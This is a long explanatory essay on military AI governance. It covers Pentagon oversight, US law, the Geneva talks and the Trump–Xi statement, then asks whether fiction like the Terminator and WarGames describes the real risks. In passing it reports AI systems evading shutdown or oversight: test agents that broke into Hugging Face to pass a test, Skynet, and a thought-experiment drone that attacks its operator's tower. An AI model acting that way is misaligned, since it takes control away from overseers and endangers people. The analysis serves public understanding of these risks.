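KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the GAO's survey of 10 officials about 10 projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

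Identifying risks, as six did, is not necessarily a bad sign, because a careful team looks for risks and finds some. The four whose requirements did not match the tenets broke no rule, because the tenets are guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. However, some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the answers do not show that anyone violated the directive.

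The sample is also far too small to represent the department, which has more than 300 AI projects. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes it as 10 selected uses of AI in 10 parts of the department, most of which had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent.

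According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete.

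Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with that plan, so reviewers may have to check a weapon against standards and methods that the department has not finished developing.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

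### A draft law and a new command

Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026 that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and spell out part of what human judgment involves.

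The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in its operation and shut it down. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. The draft would bar AI from any part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

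The requirement for intervention, if read strictly, goes further than the directive, because a drone that hunts targets on its own while its communications are jammed cannot receive an order to stop. The department might reply that a timer that ends the mission satisfies the requirement. Either reading could prevail, since the committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

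A committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Senator Mark Kelly's two separate bills, one on human responsibility and one on protecting soldiers' skills, had not passed by 22 November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

Hegseth also needs Congress to pass legislation for the Autonomous Warfare Command, because it would be a new combatant command. He announced it in September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a 30 November memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo sets a target of October 2027 for the command's initial capability.

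Under the 2023 directive, the command could not approve its own weapons, because the reviewers are senior officials outside it. The important change for human control would be a revised directive that gave it that power, because the people responsible for fielding drones quickly would then also decide whether the drones were ready.

### What would a person have to be able to do?

People outside the Pentagon usually call for "meaningful human control". American officials have called that phrase vague and preferred "within a responsible human chain of command", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US agree on AI risks*. The criticism is fair, but the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as vague. The dispute matters because different readings of "control" would permit different weapons.

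| What a person must be able to do | What this would mean for the drones over the refugee column |
|---|---|
| Approve each attack | They stop attacking when the link fails |
| Suspend the weapon at any time | The commander cannot send them where they are likely to lose contact |
| Understand the weapon and set its limits beforehand | The commander can send them if tests justify confidence in those limits |

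Approving each attack can be a formality if the approval is hurried, even though this reading sounds the strictest. The last reading permits the most autonomy and depends heavily on preparation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that either phrase requires a robust understanding of where a system works and where it fails, which comes from development, testing and training. If those are poor, the commander has little basis for judgement before launch.

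China's 2021 position paper on military AI comes closest to the second reading because it called for people to be able to suspend an AI weapon's operation at any time. That is stricter than the American directive, but a position paper does not bind Chinese commanders, and outsiders cannot check whether they follow it.

Britain has focused on making named people responsible for procedures. Its main policy on military AI, JSP 936, dates from 2024. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that each part of the Ministry of Defence responded by nominating a senior officer, who must ensure that their part has processes to address the ministry's ethical principles. Reviews under the American directive cover particular weapons, while these British officers oversee an organisation's overall use of AI. Both governments set these policies for themselves and can change them.

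Brazil wants a treaty that sets limits. The organisation Lex International lists Brazil, Ireland and Norway among the states that wanted to open negotiations in November 2026, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations ask states for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. Such a rule would probably still allow a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. It would ban an autonomous weapon designed to attack people, whereas the Pentagon would send that weapon to senior review.

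### The Geneva conference

Countries negotiate rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. In 2019 they agreed on principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons, but the principles are not legally binding.

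On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. The report left the instrument's legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). According to News.at, the text also defined lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main points of dispute.

The convention's review conference then met from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. The Greek site InfoCom reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Ukraine, which says it has tested a fully autonomous drone system, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

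Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states agreed the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee a month earlier.

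Nakamitsu has a point, because the convention's member states had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything. But the agreement does not require any army to change a weapon, and the same states can block a protocol in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would not need Russian or American consent, but their treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban.

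### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

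Those statements set quite different limits. Suppose a general approves an offensive, and a thousand drones then choose their own targets for a week. The operation may comply with a rule about major actions, because a human launched it, but it would probably break a rule about "any military decisions".

No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

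Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even with a written text, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

Narrower promises would be easier to understand. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes two experts' proposals since then for further limits. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants both countries to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. That would fill a gap left by Directive 3000.09, which does not cover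 cyber weapons. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

The table separates binding rules from policies, drafts and political statements.

| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Existing laws of war | Every state and its armed forces, including when they use autonomous weapons |
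| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense, whose leaders can revise it |
| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence, as internal policy |
| Responsible-AI tenets | Nobody formally, because they are guidance in a memo |
| Senate committee's draft | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| Geneva principles of 2019 | Nobody legally |
| Geneva agreement of 2026 | The convention's members, but only to continue the work |
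| Trump–Xi understanding | Nobody legally, and only an American official has described its military terms |

### Can law reach software in the field?

Even a binding rule, such as a law requiring weapons to have a stop function, faces the objection that compliance is hard to check after delivery. Officials can examine the version that a company delivers, but they cannot see what software each drone is running a year and several updates later, or how it behaves in a different climate against an enemy who has learned to fool it.

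One reply is that testing continues after approval. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests, to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The part of the department that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

This helps, but testing may not keep up. Suppose the enemy changes its decoys every two weeks, engineers update the drones each time, and a realistic field trial takes six weeks. By the time the trial ends, the software it tested is three versions out of date. Simulation is faster but covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

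The directive requires a new senior review only for substantial changes, so ten minor updates could together greatly widen what a drone accepts as a tank without triggering one. The department could reduce this risk by comparing each new version with the one senior officials approved, instead of the previous version.

Testing also needs money and testers. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate draft gives that office a central role. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that another GAO review found the department's policies did not fully reflect the best commercial practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The GAO was mainly concerned with speed and efficiency, but early and repeated tests would also give engineers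 more chances to find dangerous faults.

A second response is to keep records that can show afterwards what software a weapon was running. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI to write or test code have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains. The Senate draft would add records of how a weapon chose its targets.

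A jet can return with such records, but a loitering munition destroys its log when it explodes. It could transmit the log during flight, but the signal might be jammed or reveal the munition's position. As a safer minimum, the launch station could store the software version, the settings and the order before launch. Investigators would then know what the munition was permitted to attack, though not what its camera showed.

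Command responsibility gives officers a reason to want tests and records. If a commander sends out drones that he knows will fire on ambulances, he is responsible however complicated the software is. The case against him is much weaker if nobody knew about the fault. In Just Security's example of the swarm that pursues scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

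The Senate's proposed repository could strengthen such cases. If one unit reported that its drones mistake buses for armoured carriers, a commander using the same version would find it harder to claim he could not have known about the fault. This would work only if units reported their failures honestly and commanders could read the reports.

The objection is right that no law can guarantee what software will do in the field, but law can require people to produce evidence and punish those who ignore it. This works best inside a country whose courts and auditors can demand records. Rival armies will not let each other inspect their targeting code, so a treaty would have to rely much more on captured weapons. The Russian drones that Ukraine examined in 2026 had no antennas for contact with an operator. If a treaty required supervisors to be able to stop any weapon that selects its own targets,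 such wreckage would be evidence of a breach, though manufacturers could later hide breaches by fitting dummy antennas.

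## Do Frankenstein and the Terminator describe the real danger?

Supporters of a treaty often call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and news reports about the talks often carry a picture of the Terminator. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter write in Good Authority that opponents of a ban accuse these supporters of using films to frighten the public. But the best-known stories describe quite different failures, and some are much closer to recorded accidents than others.

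### Which control fails?

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and runs away from it the same night, so supervision is the first control to fail. He sets the creature no limits and teaches it nothing. It learns to speak by spying on a family, and it turns to murder only after people have beaten it, shot it and driven it away. A court then hangs an innocent servant for the creature's first murder. Victor is sure he knows the real killer but keeps quiet.

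The creature later offers to leave Europe if Victor makes it a mate. Victor starts making her and then destroys her, partly because she might refuse to honour "a compact made before her creation". An army that installs a new version of an AI model has a milder form of this problem, because the results of its tests on the old version may not apply to the new one.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people made of living tissue. A company sells them as cheap workers, and governments also use them as soldiers. One of the company's scientists secretly makes a few hundred of them more human. The robots eventually revolt and kill every human except one builder. Nobody had checked the scientist's changes, and the company had kept selling robots because customers kept ordering them.

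The robots in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) obey three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. An engineer on Mercury sends a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium but doesn't stress that he and his colleague will die without it. Speedy's makers have strengthened his third law, which makes him protect himself, because he was expensive. Near the selenium pool, the danger makes that law as strong as the casual order, so he runs in circles. The men can't reach him by radio because it doesn't carry beyond two miles there. One of them risks his own life in front of Speedy so that the first law overrides the other two.

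Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 10/*r*, where *r* is his distance from the pool in kilometres. The two balance at *r* = 5, so Speedy stays 5 km away. An order five times as urgent would have brought him to 1 km. Annett and Giordano's proposal to turn a commander's intent into weightings could fail in the same way, because two sensible weightings can balance at a point where the machine does nothing useful. Asimov's first law would not help an armed robot either, since it forbids shooting enemy soldiers.

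Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) deals most directly with command. An American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, using a plan that lets a lower commander retaliate if Washington has been destroyed. The bombers' radios then reject any message without a code that only he knows, and he kills himself. Another officer guesses the code, and the recall reaches every surviving bomber except one, because a missile has damaged its radio. Its crew carry out what they believe is a valid order, and their bomb triggers a Soviet machine that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off. The disaster happens without any machine rebelling, partly because the plan delegated authority in advance, the radios required a code, and the bombers continued by default when they lost contact.

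In *WarGames* (1983), some American missile officers fail to launch in a drill they think is real, so the military gives the job to a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer's simulated Soviet attack appears on the warning screens as a real one, and the computer then tries to win the game by launching real missiles. Officials cannot unplug it, because the lost-link default of the computers in the missile silos is to treat silence as the destruction of headquarters and launch.

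The film's false alarm had a precedent. In November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Congress's auditors examined the incident in a 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In the film, too, the general holds back and telephones the bases that the missiles should have hit. In both cases, people found the error by checking information from outside the machine.

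In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that a defence computer came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the military puts the computer, Skynet, in charge of strategic defence after uncrewed bombers with related computers have flown with a perfect record. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home.

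| Story | Control that fails | Kind of failure | Closest recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Supervision by the maker | Human fails to supervise | AI agents in a British test in July 2026, whose runs nobody watched live |
| *R.U.R.* | Checks on changes to the product | Insider interferes, then the machines pursue their own aim | No revolt on record |
| "Runaround" | Balance between built-in rules | Machine errs because of its design | No close match |
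| *Dr. Strangelove* | Recall | Insider takes control | The Reaper that stopped responding over Afghanistan in 2009, though without an insider |
| *WarGames* | Separation of exercises from war | Intruder gets in and the machine errs | The NORAD false alarm of 1979 |
| *Terminator 2* | Shutdown | Machine pursues something nobody ordered | The test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though they controlled no weapons |

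### What the stories leave out

None of the six stories is mainly about misidentification, which led to a combined 293 deaths in the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. Jamming hardly appears in them either. No weapon is publicly known to have killed anyone in pursuit of an aim it formed itself.

Misidentification does appear in scenes that people tend to forget. The Terminator's target is a woman named Sarah Connor, and Skynet's records contain little more than her name and city. The machine looks in a telephone book and starts killing every Sarah Connor listed. It is carrying out its mission exactly, but the target description also fits the wrong people. *RoboCop* (1987) has an even closer parallel to a problem in the laws of war. At a boardroom demonstration, an executive points a pistol at a security robot and drops it when the robot tells him to. The robot does not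 detect that he has complied and shoots him.

If we count past deaths, ordinary failures look far more important than Skynet. That comparison is right for a Patriot battery or a Harpy, but it is much less informative about AI agents, because armed forces have only recently begun to use them and few agents, if any, have controlled a weapon.

*Terminator 2* anticipated that shutdown can be an obstacle to whatever a machine is trying to do. The films are useful for understanding the conflict over control, but they mislead about why a machine would resist. The robot in the off-switch game can have a reason to bypass its supervisor without fear or hatred, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test.

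The sequel also has a good example of literal obedience. A boy orders a captured and reprogrammed Terminator not to kill anyone, and it then shoots a guard in the legs, saying the man will live. It has followed the order, but the boy plainly wanted more restraint.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 a story spread that seemed to confirm the films. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a real simulation. In PolitiFact's summary, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave the final instruction. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, it attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was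 using.

According to DailyAI, the society had published this under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?". The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* went further, likening the drone to the Terminator. On 2 June the society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* adds that the Air Force had never run the experiment, but that he still thought the outcome plausible.

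A simple scoring rule shows what must be true for the story to work. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids it to attack four of them.

| What the drone does | If silence means permission | If silence means no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 points | 60 points |
| Cuts off the operator before the first attack | 100 points | 0 points |

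If the drone may attack whenever it hears nothing from the operator, it gains 40 points by cutting off the operator. A penalty for killing the operator would still let it destroy the communications tower instead. But if the drone must receive approval for each attack, it has a reason to protect the tower. Hamilton's drone apparently needed a human's final instruction, yet attacking the tower makes sense only if it could fire without one. The drone would also have to understand what the tower was for, which takes much more than recognising missile sites in a picture.

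As a thought experiment, Hamilton's story is a reasonable warning against relying on penalties when a lock on the weapon would work better. The agent incidents of July 2026 make the general mechanism more credible than it was in 2023, but the story is still not evidence that a drone behaved this way.

### Do films make people oppose these weapons?

Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If a reminder of science fiction frightened people, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons.

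The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that the label did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons. But with about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in opposition of less than about six percentage points. It also measured only the effect of a reminder, because Americans who answered the film questions last had still grown up with the Terminator.

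People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. This is only a correlation, and fans may differ from other people in ways that explain it. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so this is better evidence that science fiction affects opinion, though only for that group. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from fears about the weapons themselves, and note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views.

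For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 510 people in each of four countries in the winter of 2022–23. In India 57 per cent said that popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate AI weapons, as did 51 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in France. In Japan 51 per cent were unsure. But when asked how popular culture had influenced them, 42 to 76 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, said they didn't know.

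People are often poor judges of what has influenced them, so these percentages do not measure the films' effect. The written answers are more informative. Respondents worried about an uprising, but also about malicious people using AI and about machines malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues therefore suggested that the Terminator image may matter less than many assume. One French respondent appeared to believe that Asimov's three laws were regulations in force.

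### How opinion changes with the question

Public opposition also depends on what people think the weapons would do. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios and found that opposition weakened when autonomous weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that every scenario except the baseline favoured the weapons. She wrote that Horowitz would have protested if she had primed people with weapons that went haywire or slaughtered civilians. She thought the best way to measure public opinion was to ask plainly worded questions without any scenario.

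In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) called Carpenter's earlier survey path-breaking and the starting point for his own work. A plain poll measures what people think before they hear any arguments, while an experiment measures how far a particular argument moves them. Horowitz's scenarios show that opposition can fall, but Carpenter is right that they cannot show how much it might rise after an accident.

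A later experiment, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that this information affected support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So people do respond to the risk of misidentification when they learn about it, even though the best-known stories are mostly about something else.

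In the most widely quoted poll, from 2018, 61 per cent of adults across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). Human Rights Watch commissioned the poll for the campaign against such weapons. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a later poll of 28 countries, also found 61 per cent opposed. Among these opponents, 66 per cent said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent worried about accountability and 42 per cent about technical failures.

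Comparisons between countries need care. In Ipsos' 2018 poll, support for autonomous weapons was highest in India, at 50 per cent, and opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78 per cent. When Ipsos ran another online poll in 2024, it warned that its samples in both countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population (Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024)).

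*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey, conducted in January 2026, of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system was the least popular use in every country. Support for lethal uses fell as the machine's independence grew, so respondents did not treat all military AI as killer robots.

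The best predictor of support for the six uses together was the belief that AI benefits society. People who scored one point higher on its seven-point scale were on average 0.45 points more supportive, other things being equal. The belief that machines should never decide to kill was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together, but its association with opposition to the fully autonomous system was about eight times as strong.

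Surprisingly, people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own army to have a technology they fear in an enemy's hands. If so, a frightening film could increase support for military AI as well as opposition to it. But the survey did not test the effect of any film, and it questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether one attitude causes another.

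American opinion has also favoured limits in the dispute over Anthropic's terms. About three quarters of 2,200 adults polled in March 2026 supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026). The publisher is an advocacy group, and supporting limits is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

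### The president who watched WarGames

A film may matter more if someone with power sees it. The journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) describes how President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on protecting government computers and communications.

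The order of events makes it likely that the film prompted Reagan's question and that his question led officials to act. It is much harder to show that the directive depended on the film, because officials had other reasons to act. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that shared computers were vulnerable to intruders. In the summer of 1983, the FBI also traced real break-ins, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, to young hackers in Milwaukee.

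Ware had also advised the film's writers, so *WarGames* partly conveyed an expert's warning to a president who might never have read his paper. The directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, who were a real threat, but not with the film's other danger, a computer that could launch missiles by itself.

### Distraction or warning?

Critics worry that such stories direct attention to the wrong things. Ed Finn, whose New York Times essay prompted Young and Carpenter's article, called science fiction about rogue machines a dangerous way to think about AI, because stories influence how people decide AI should operate. Bode and colleagues describe a similar concern among researchers that the idea of superintelligent machines distracts from AI's more mundane uses and hides the people and companies behind it. A minister thinking of Skynet might pay for a better off switch and neglect the transponders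 and crew training that could have prevented the Patriot shootdowns.

This imagery can also help people who want to play down a risk. Policy Forum points out that in the 1990s debates on human embryo research, scientists and their political allies mentioned Frankenstein more often than their opponents did, to reassure the public about what they were not doing. A weapons maker can likewise say truthfully that it is not building the Terminator, even if its drone often mistakes tractors for tanks.

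Others think fiction gets people to consider risks they would otherwise ignore. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* cites research suggesting that the image of the Terminator draws people into the policy debate. Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* adds that armed forces use invented scenarios to plan for future wars, so civilians should write their own. This argument is strongest for dangers with little history, since accident statistics would not have led anyone to ask, for example, what a planning agent might do to avoid being stopped.

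These stories are probably most useful as prompts for tests. Based on *Dr. Strangelove*, an air force could check whether a recall still works when one aircraft's radio is broken. Based on *WarGames*, it could feed exercise data into a copy of the warning system and see whether anyone notices. Based on the telephone-book scene in *The Terminator*, testers could give a targeting aid a name that several people share and count how many of them it recommends as targets.
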